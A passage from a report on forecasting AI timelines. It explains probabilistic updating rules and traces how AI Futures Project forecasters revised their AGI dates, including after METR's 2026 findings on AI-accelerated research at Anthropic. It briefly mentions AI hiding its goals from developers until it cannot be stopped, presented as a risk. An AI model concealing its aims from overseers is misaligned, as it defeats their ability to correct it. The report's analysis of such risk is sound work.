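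A slower takeoff would also give developers more chances to correct an AI's goals, as long as they can see what is wrong. If the AI hides its goals until nobody can stop it, as Kokotajlo fears, a slow takeoff might only postpone the catastrophe.

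## When should a forecast of timing move?

People who disagree about how fast AI will improve after AGI can find out who was right only as the years pass, and they keep revising their dates in the meantime. Probability theory can help distinguish sound revisions from careless ones because it limits how forecasters can expect their own beliefs to change.

### The average of later beliefs

Today's probability of a fixed event should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

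P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with witch-hunters who broke it. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote in 1631 that accusers took a wicked life as proof of witchcraft, and a good life too, because witches pretend to be virtuous. If a good life is evidence of guilt, a wicked one has to be evidence of innocence. Likewise, a forecaster who moves their AGI forecast earlier when a new model impresses them has to move it later when one disappoints.

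The two possible changes must balance, but they don't have to be equally likely. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the next model will continue the present trend. If it does, their probability of AGI by 2030 might rise by one percentage point. If it doesn't, the probability has to fall by nine, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. A release that goes as the forecaster expected should therefore hardly change their forecast.

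### When a year passes without AGI

The imaginary forecaster from the start of this report gave TED-AI a 22% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028, 14% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 36% after that. If 2027 ends without TED-AI and the forecaster has learned nothing else, they should cross out 2027 and divide each remaining figure by the 78% that is left. The table repeats this calculation for each further year without TED-AI.

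| At the start of | Median | Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 | Chance of arrival that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2029 | 64% | 22% |
| 2028 | 2030 | 54% | 23% |
| 2029 | After 2030 | 40% | 23% |
| 2030 | After 2030 | 22% | 22% |

After one quiet year, the median moves from 2029 to 2030 and the probability of arrival by 2030 falls from 64% to 53.8%. This agrees with the rule, because TED-AI had a 22% chance of arriving in 2027, which would have raised the probability to 100%:

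(0.22 × 100%) + (0.78 × 53.8%) = 64%

In January 2027, the forecaster can be 78% sure that their figure for 2030 will be lower a year later. They still shouldn't lower it in advance, because the small, likely fall balances a large, unlikely rise. They should not expect the figure to fall on average across all outcomes, including those where TED-AI arrives.

The rule doesn't apply to medians. Suppose someone gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2060, and is about to learn which it will be. Their median is 2030, but the average of their possible later medians is 2042. If AGI doesn't arrive, a median must eventually move later, and the forecaster could have published the whole table above in January 2027. A later median therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone made a mistake.

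How far the median moves depends on how the tail is spread. If the 36% after 2030 is spread at three percentage points a year, a 2028 without AGI moves the median from 2030 to the end of 2032. If it is spread at one point a year, the median moves to the end of 2036. A forecaster with a long tail can push their median back six years in one year without learning anything except that AGI hasn't come.

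Forecasters can estimate the effect of time without listing every year. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction*, a post on an effective altruism forum, gives a formula for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment, provided it hasn't happened yet. If the chance that it won't happen by the deadline is q today, that chance rises to q^(3/4) once a quarter of the time has passed without it. Here q is 36%, and 0.36^(3/4) is 46%, which again leaves a 54% chance of arrival.

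On this assumption, the chance of arrival is about 22.5% every year, and the median stays roughly 2.7 years away until transformative AI arrives. Someone who says "less than three years away" every January may therefore be consistent. But ten years in a row without arrival would have only an 8% chance of happening, so by then they should doubt the 22.5%.

During a long wait, an event can become less likely to happen at all but more likely to happen soon. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk at all has fallen to 33%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%. Someone waiting for AGI could similarly become less sure that it will come by 2040 but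 more worried about next year. In the table, the chance for the coming year hardly changes because the forecaster assigned less probability to each later year.

### Changes of mind that people can see coming

Yudkowsky complained on Facebook about watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and wondered whether Metaculus would do better to forecast what its own forecast would be in three years. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replies that sound forecasts often move steadily in one direction. Someone who thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election should expect the next piece of news to favor that candidate more often than not. Their estimate will usually rise slowly and occasionally drop sharply. Forecasts of the year an event will happen behave similarly when they have a long tail of later dates. The average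 date usually drifts toward the most likely year and occasionally jumps much later, so dates that keep getting earlier, like those on Metaculus, don't prove that its forecasters were slow to learn.

Lewis also warns against giving too much credit to people who seem to have been ahead of the crowd. Suppose the crowd correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and one forecaster gives each 99%. Nine of the events happen, and each time the crowd appears to move toward the bold forecaster. Yet that forecaster's Brier score, a measure of error, is 0.196, which is worse than the crowd's 0.180.

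The same reasoning applies to forecasts of outcome. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. That risk will probably rise to 10% after a mile, because they probably won't see the sign, even though they expect to survive. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably harmless may well grow more worried as it approaches and less worried once it has arrived.

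There is a limit to how much more worried someone can reasonably expect to become. Carlsmith points out that nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability of something will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. If someone whose probability is 5% thought it was 60% likely to reach 10% or more, the average of their possible later probabilities would be at least 6%, so their probability should already be at least 6%.

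Carlsmith thinks he broke this rule. In 2021 he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that developers would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk of about 8% if they did build it. He soon realized that if he were looking at such a machine, he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk warrants, and he more than doubled the 5%. Becoming certain that advanced AI would arrive by 2070 could only have raised the 5% to about 8%, so the rest of the increase must have come from a change in how dangerous he thought it would be.

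He suggests a way to catch this mistake early, which is to imagine the future you already expect and ask how worried you would be in it. Writing before GPT-6 existed, he supposed that someone was 80% sure it would be "scary smart", and would put the risk of doom at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. Their risk estimate should already be

(0.80 × 50%) + (0.20 × 10%) = 42%

A forecaster who says 10% because the whole thing still feels unreal is putting off an update until something they already expect frightens them. Checking a forecast against an expected later reaction works only if that reaction is more reliable than the present one. Carlsmith notes that a person with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash today merely because they will panic on the plane.

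### How much movement is too much?

A forecaster can also change their mind too often. One of Carlsmith's readers calculated that someone at 20% should expect less than a 0.5% chance of rising to 30% and falling back to 20% ten times. Each rise has at most a 2/3 chance and each fall at most a 7/8 chance, so the chance of all ten cycles is at most (2/3 × 7/8)^10, or about 0.0046.

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a general test. They measure the movement of a probability p by squaring each change and adding up the squares, and they measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who follows the rules of probability,

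expected sum of (new p − old p)² = expected fall in p × (1 − p)

Roughly, people should change their minds only as much as they learn. When the answer becomes known, all the uncertainty disappears, so the expected movement equals the uncertainty at the start. The imaginary forecaster's probability of TED-AI by 2030 begins at 64%, so its movement should average 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.230. If the forecaster learns only whether TED-AI has arrived, the probability can take five paths.

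| TED-AI arrives | Chance | Probability of arrival by 2030, year by year | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 22% | 64% → 100% | 0.130 |
| 2028 | 18% | 64% → 54% → 100% | 0.223 |
| 2029 | 14% | 64% → 54% → 40% → 100% | 0.389 |
| 2030 | 10% | 64% → 54% → 40% → 22% → 100% | 0.675 |
| After 2030 | 36% | 64% → 54% → 40% → 22% → 0% | 0.110 |

Weighting each movement by its chance gives 0.230, as it should. But no single path has exactly that movement, and the steady decline in the last row has less than half of it. Augenblick and Rabin prove that one series of small changes can never show that a forecaster is moving too little. One series can show that a forecaster is moving too much, but only if the movement is extreme. For a probability that starts at 50%, they prove that total movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. A forecaster who swings by 30 points each time adds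 0.09 per swing, so reaching that total would take about 23 swings, or more than two decades of yearly forecasts.

The test is more useful for people who answer many questions. When Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found about 20% more movement than the forecasters' gains in certainty could justify. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. So these forecasters tended to move too much, the opposite of the sluggishness Yudkowsky complains about. Forecasting AI may be different, since few of its long-range questions have been settled.

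Passing the test doesn't make a forecast accurate. A forecaster who ignores half the news can pass, because their beliefs look like those of someone who never received it. Lewis recommends checking for underconfidence by seeing whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. He would detect sluggishness by checking whether people's later forecasts on a question are more underconfident than their first ones. Both checks also need a record of many settled questions.

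Dates are harder to test than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational person, unless you know how uncertain that person was initially. Suppose a forecaster's average date goes from 2030 to 2035, then to 2029 and then to 2033. The squared changes are 25, 36 and 16, which add up to 77. That total is unremarkable if the forecaster began with a standard deviation of ten years, which is a variance of 100. If the standard deviation was three years, the variance was only 9, and the forecaster either was badly overconfident or is overreacting to news. Comparing squared changes with the initial variance works only for averages, and most AI forecasters publish medians. They need to publish more of the distribution before anyone can judge their revisions.

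### Four reasons for a new date

A forecast date can change because time has passed, or because the forecaster has seen new evidence, changed their model or changed their definition of transformative AI. Each of these reasons should affect a forecast of outcome differently.

Each year that passes without AGI lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed deadline. The imaginary forecaster thought one arrival in ten would end in catastrophe by 2030. If they still think so after a 2027 without AGI, their p(doom) by 2030 falls from 6.4% to 5.4%. The total risk, with no deadline, changes much less. If AGI hasn't come by 2030, someone with Lifland's 2022 estimates should lower their total risk only from 50.5% to 49.5%. A forecaster who gives arrivals before 2040 an 80% risk and later ones 20% should go from 42.2% to 38.5%. Both calculations assume that people used the extra years as well as the forecaster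 expected. If safety research stalled, later arrivals are more dangerous than the forecaster thought.

**New evidence.** The size of the change should depend on how much more likely the evidence is if AGI is near than if it isn't. After the quiet 2027, the imaginary forecaster's odds on TED-AI by 2030 are 7 to 6. Suppose a new model then does something that is twice as likely if TED-AI will arrive by 2030 as it is otherwise. The odds become 14 to 6, a probability of 70%, which more than makes up for the quiet year. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Anyone who revises their date after every benchmark score and interview is therefore likely to overreact.

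How new evidence should change a forecast of outcome depends on what the evidence is about. A model's high score on a coding test suggests that transformative AI will arrive earlier, so it should raise the estimated risk only as far as the forecaster thinks earlier arrival is more dangerous. Proof that the same model hides its aims from its developers should raise the estimated risk for every arrival date, even if the forecast of timing doesn't change. Reassuring evidence should also be able to lower the estimate. Carlsmith once overheard someone say they would accept empirical evidence as grounds for concern, but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort, which is one-sided in the same way as the witch trials Spee described.

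**A changed model.** Forecasters sometimes find that they reasoned badly from evidence they already had. Another of Carlsmith's readers recalls an argument from around 2018 to 2021. OpenAI had reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so growth would have to stop, and AI would stagnate unless AGI came first. The doubling time turned out to be more like six to ten months. This removed an argument for a long delay before AGI, even though growth was slower, because developers could afford to keep going for longer.

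Conservation of expected evidence is a poor guide to such corrections, because few forecasters have worked out in advance how likely each of their assumptions is to be wrong. Carlsmith advises forecasters to "just say oops" and move straight to the better estimate. A forecaster who spreads an eight-year correction over four announcements to look steady already knows which way the later ones will go, so the earlier ones don't give the forecaster's best estimate.

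Learning which model is right can also take a long time. In *Learning About the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) simulated forecasters of interest rates who reasoned perfectly but started with mistaken beliefs about how long changes in rates last. After 70 years of data, they were still far from the truth, and their errors followed predictable patterns. People learn faster from things that repeat, such as the weather, but the first arrival of AGI will happen only once. A long run of revisions in the same direction might therefore come from honest, rational forecasters who started with a bad model, but that is no reason to trust their next date.

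Correcting a model of timing should change the estimate of risk only through the dates, unless the corrected assumption also matters to the risk forecast. If a forecaster fixes an arithmetic mistake and their date for the Automated Coder moves two years later, they have learned nothing about whether AI will have good aims. But if they decide that AI speeds up its own improvement less than they thought, they should expect a slower takeoff as well as a later date, and both could change their estimate of the risk.

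**A changed definition.** A forecaster who used "AGI" for a capable office assistant and now uses it for TED-AI will give a later date without having changed their mind. Their probability of extinction by 2100 should stay the same, but their p(doom | AGI) has to change because the condition is different. Suppose they put extinction by 2100 at 12% and think it could happen only after TED-AI. If the office assistant has a 96% chance of arriving by then and TED-AI has an 80% chance, the risk given AGI rises from 12% / 96% = 12.5% to 12% / 80% = 15%. A new condition affects dates in the same way as a new definition. The AI Futures Project began to assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so its dates from before and after that change are not forecasts of quite the same thing.

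These causes often act together. Suppose a forecaster's median moves from 2029 to 2032 during 2027. The quiet year might have added one year, an impressive new AI model taken one off, a corrected spreadsheet added two and a stricter definition added one. Someone who saw only the two dates might conclude that AI had progressed more slowly than the forecaster expected, when it had progressed faster. To prevent this, the forecaster can rerun the corrected spreadsheet with the old definition and last year's evidence, then add the other changes one at a time and publish the median after each.

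## How have the authors of AI 2027 changed their dates?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have come closer than most forecasters to publishing such a record. In January 2026, after several newspapers had misreported their views, their group, the AI Futures Project, listed their past dates and most of the reasons behind them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table gives the date by which each man thought AGI was 50% likely to have arrived. They now use AGI to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), but some of the older forecasts were about something else.

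| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred later) | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred later) | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 (for a "point of no return") | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 (for transformative AI) |
| Early to mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
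| April 2025 | 2028 (since February) | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

### Why the dates moved earlier, then later

Lifland reconstructed Kokotajlo's first two medians, 2070 and 2050, from single probabilities. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised that to 40%. A probability for one year doesn't determine a median, since someone who says 30% by 2040 might have a median of 2055 or 2100. Kokotajlo had clearly come to expect AGI sooner, but the size of the drop in his median is a guess.

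Kokotajlo's forecast next dropped from 2050 to 2030 in less than a year, but he was also forecasting a different event. In November 2020 he was predicting when we would reach a point of no return, after which people could do little to prevent a catastrophe, and which could come before AGI. His median was 2029 in August 2021 and 2027 by December 2022, when he was working at OpenAI. It stayed at 2027 for two years, although his November 2023 forecast was for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

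Kokotajlo moved his date to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. They estimated when AI would master a benchmark of research tasks, then added time for the gaps between doing well on the benchmark and doing real engineering. Kokotajlo suspected that he found this convincing because larger training runs had recently been improving models less than before. In August, after talking to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he gave the end of 2029 as his date. By November he was saying that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. In the roughly three years between December 2022 and January 2026, his date for AGI moved about three and a half years later, from four and a half years away to nearly five.

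Lifland started with much later dates. In 2021 he deliberately discounted early forecasts, because he thought people who go into AI tend to be those who expect it soon. He moved his date to 2050 in July 2022, after AI did far better than he had predicted on MATH and MMLU, benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. By January 2024 his date was 2038. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was probably because AI had progressed faster than he expected, as with GPT-4. He attributes his next change, to 2035, at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner.

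Lifland changed his forecast for TED-AI to 2032 and then 2031 based on the project's first mathematical models. Two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, because he thought the models might be wrong or leave something out, and he added a year for TED-AI. In July 2025 he pushed his TED-AI forecast later, to 2033, after correcting the models and seeing evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down. He then changed it to 2035 after early results from a new model.

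His expected takeoff had also lengthened. In April 2025 his medians for the superhuman coder and TED-AI were one year apart. In January 2026 his medians were early 2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for TED-AI, about three years apart.

### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The project released the new model, called the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. Its central quantity is effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a better algorithm achieves the same performance with half the chips, a company that adopts it and keeps using all its chips doubles its effective compute.

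The calculation starts with how fast companies are adding chips and researchers, which determines how fast effective compute grows. The next step is to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. As AI takes over more of the coding, research speeds up, so effective compute grows faster and the next improvement comes sooner. Once coding is automated, the important skill is "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running. AI's taste also improves with effective compute, until AI can do all the research and qualifies as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The simulation then continues to TED-AI and superintelligence.

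Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so each author gives a range for each one. A computer runs the model many times, drawing values at random from the ranges, and the runs form a distribution of dates. Each author then adjusts that distribution for whatever the model leaves out. In January 2026, Lifland set his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's. He set his median for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out how AI could help make chips and run the wider economy.

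The hardest step is estimating how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs. At first the authors used METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The authors estimated how long the horizon would have to be for an Automated Coder and how fast it was doubling.

Suppose that AI can complete two-hour tasks 80% of the time, and that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow 1,000-fold, which takes roughly ten doublings. Ten doublings would take 40 months at four months each, or 55 months at five and a half months each. A requirement of three working years would add 1.6 doublings. The doublings may also speed up. If the first took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, all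 ten would take 26 months. The authors stopped relying only on time horizons partly because people disagree strongly about this speedup, and partly because nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder.

### The April 2026 update

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project explained that METR's revised measurements showed a faster trend, and that newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on it. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon he required from three years to one.

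In the example above, Kokotajlo's two changes would shorten the wait from 64 months to 40. He based the faster doubling time on new measurements, but the shorter requirement was a change to his model, made because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Someone equally impressed could have kept the requirement at three years and expected AI to reach it sooner.

The authors also gave some weight to evidence from outside the model. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Researchers they respected at AI companies kept predicting earlier dates for automated AI research than the authors did. The authors' medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, which would put Kokotajlo's around mid-2029 and Lifland's around mid-2033.

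### Coding speed and revenue

In August the authors added two more ways to estimate what an Automated Coder requires. Their favorite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they subtract 1 and assume that the rest grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

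In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

| Estimate changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
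| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The forecast depends little on the level of uplift an Automated Coder needs, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. But it depends heavily on how much AI helps today, and estimates of this vary widely. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic survey in April 2026, staff reported an average of 4.

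Staff surveys are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the risk of automated research, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and people's difficulty in judging their own speed. The growth rate is even less reliable. The authors calculated it from a rise in uplift from 1.25 to 4 over seven months, but the 1.25 was a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the 4 was a geometric mean from another survey. Taken at face value, the rise implies a doubling time of about two months. They lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to colleagues.

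The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The AI Futures Project extends that relationship and guesses what a company's annual revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers rather than train models.

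All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The methods use different data, but he chose the uncertain values in each. The authors say they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results. Kokotajlo also checked the date against *AI 2027*. If events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

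These were the authors' forecasts in August, after their own adjustments.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of Automated Coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters described their dates as slightly shorter than in April. Kokotajlo's median had moved about half a year earlier, though the August forecasts were the first to rule out deliberate slowdowns. Halstead, publishing a forecast with the project for the first time, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland also kept his date later than the model's, to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, when his forecast of 2030 for a superhuman coder later looked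 more sensible than the model's December 2028.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

Less than three months later, on November 10, 2026, the project moved the SAR to 2027, mainly because of METR's investigation of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

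METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. *前OpenAI研究员改口*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterward. METR estimated the speedup at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmarks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica notes that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Most of the tests had clear right answers, so progress on messier work could have sped up less.

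METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but acknowledged that this figure was a guess. The figure applies only to October 2026, since other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that guess without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other AI developers, and that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. The full evidence might make a stronger case than the public evidence does, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on the number that matters most to the forecast.

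Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. A simple calculation gets close to that figure. Progress is 1.9 times as fast, so 0.9 is new, and AI accounts for 80% of it:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

With METR's figure of 1.4 instead of 1.9, the same calculation gives 1.32.

Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is much harder than making researchers 1.7 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers the case where overall progress doubles. Suppose better algorithms and more training compute each contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one unit, algorithms have to contribute three for the total to rise from two to four. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. If both matter equally and only the researchers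 speed up, their speedup has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra squares a range of 2 to 3 and gets 4 to 9. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast.

### Why the forecast moved to 2027

The project's August forecasts had implied that an acceleration this large was very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. One reason for the surprise is that in August the authors set the current pace of AI progress at 15 points a year on Epoch's index, about half the pace METR found among Anthropic's internal models.

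In August the authors thought events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, with AI's contribution to research among the measures furthest behind. By November they calculated that, if METR was right, AI's acceleration of progress was about five months ahead of the scenario.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, in a document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5. But Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so Kokotajlo and Lifland were not the only ones who expected less.

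Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn METR's estimate into a date.

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
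| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson also points to 2027, assuming that software improvements alone can set off an explosion in AI progress. The authors put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Lifland's forecast changed the most. In August, his median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, but he now expects a more demanding milestone at least two years earlier.

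These methods are less independent than they look in the table, because they rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic. Its staff reported their own gains in speed, and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is the company's own account of how much research AI does there. If Anthropic is unusual, or if METR overestimated the acceleration, most of the dates are too early for the same reason.

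The earliest date, February 2027, is also the most fragile. With Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 40 of every 1,000 runs would match an acceleration of 1.7. Keeping only the matching runs is the right way to forecast what comes next if events really have followed one of those unlikely paths. But if the model is wrong, the runs that match in November may be wrong about later events. The authors tried to find out why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the runs to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because research then had to speed up more gradually.

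### Did extra computing power cause the acceleration?

Tadepalli's most important objection is his suspicion about compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that researchers use to test their ideas. Cotra's calculation that researchers must be about ten times as fast assumes that compute for experiments grew at its usual rate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation of Greenblatt's to show why that matters:

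software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. If the speedup comes from labor alone, researchers have to get 5.3 times as much done, because 5.3^0.55 is 2.5. If they also have twice the usual computing power for experiments, they need to get only 3 times as much done, because 3^0.55 × 2^0.45 is also 2.5. Tadepalli reports that doubling that computing power alone would make *overall* AI progress 1.24 times as fast.

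Tadepalli has no figures for the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments, but he thinks it would be crazy for the company not to have increased it. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so each chip used for testing becomes more valuable. He calculates that if Anthropic increased this computing power in proportion to the help AI gave its researchers, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to under 50%. The equation gives a similar figure, because when labor and computing power grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale), and 55% of 80% is 44%. At a share of 50%, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.45 instead of 1.7.

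He also points to Google DeepMind, which caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI on public benchmarks in the fall of 2026. DeepMind reported that AI was helping its research by an amount closer to the modest gains OpenAI reported than to what METR described at Anthropic. If AI assistance were already deciding which company leads, a company with weaker internal models should have found it hard to catch up. DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind, however.

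Lifland and colleagues published their forecast 12 days before Tadepalli first made this argument, but one of their methods partly answers it. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste still gives 2027, and it assumes only that the recent pace continues, whatever caused it, not that AI will speed up research any further. METR also saw internal data that Tadepalli did not. And if Anthropic gave its researchers more chips *because* AI had made those researchers faster, AI is indirectly responsible for the acceleration those chips produced.

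Even so, the cause affects what happens next. Better AI can keep making researchers faster, and their work can produce still better AI. But a company that raises the share of its chips it uses for experiments from 30% to 60% can't double it again, and buying more chips takes money and time. If Tadepalli is right, 2027 is still possible for the SAR, but the acceleration is less likely to reinforce itself, and forecasts that depend on that feedback are probably too early.

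### Did their estimates of the risk change too?

The authors have published a long series of dates but no matching series for the probability of catastrophe. Their January 2026 record and August update contain only dates. In the summary that opens the November update, Lifland and colleagues say that using a SAR with the wrong aims to build its successors would put humanity in "an extremely bad position", but they give no number. Kokotajlo's figure of roughly 15% applies only if the world adopts his team's plan.

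According to 凤凰网, he wrote on X on November 11 that the new forecast made him feel fear, sadness and anger. He may have felt this way because his estimate of the risk had risen, or because it was already high and he now expected the danger a year or two sooner.

Lifland's numbers from 2022 give an idea of how far his estimate should move if only the date matters. His total risk was then about 50%, with a median for AGI of about 2050. Suppose he now gave AGI a 65% chance of arriving by 2030, 20% in the 2030s, 10% from 2040 to 2060 and 5% later, and kept his old estimate of the risk for each period. His total would be

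(0.65 × 60%) + (0.20 × 55%) + (0.10 × 50%) + (0.05 × 45%) = 57%

so bringing the median forward by more than 20 years would add only about 7 points. He has had four years to change his mind about the risk in each period, and that could easily matter more.

Kokotajlo's estimate should be more sensitive to the date if he is still much less pessimistic about superintelligence that arrives after 2030. In January he put about half of his probability for TED-AI after that year. If he had put the risk at 80% for arrivals by the end of 2030 and 40% for later ones (both numbers are invented), his total risk would have been 60%. If he has since raised the chance of an arrival by 2030 to 80%, the total would now be 72%.

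Both calculations leave out deliberate slowdowns. If METR's findings lead companies or governments to agree to the pause the authors want, the total risk could rise by less than this, or fall.

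## How accurate have these forecasts been?

Most of the dates that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others give for AGI are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. But forecasters have also predicted test scores, company revenues and particular feats, and many of those predictions can now be checked. In the past two years, AI has usually done better than forecasters expected.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

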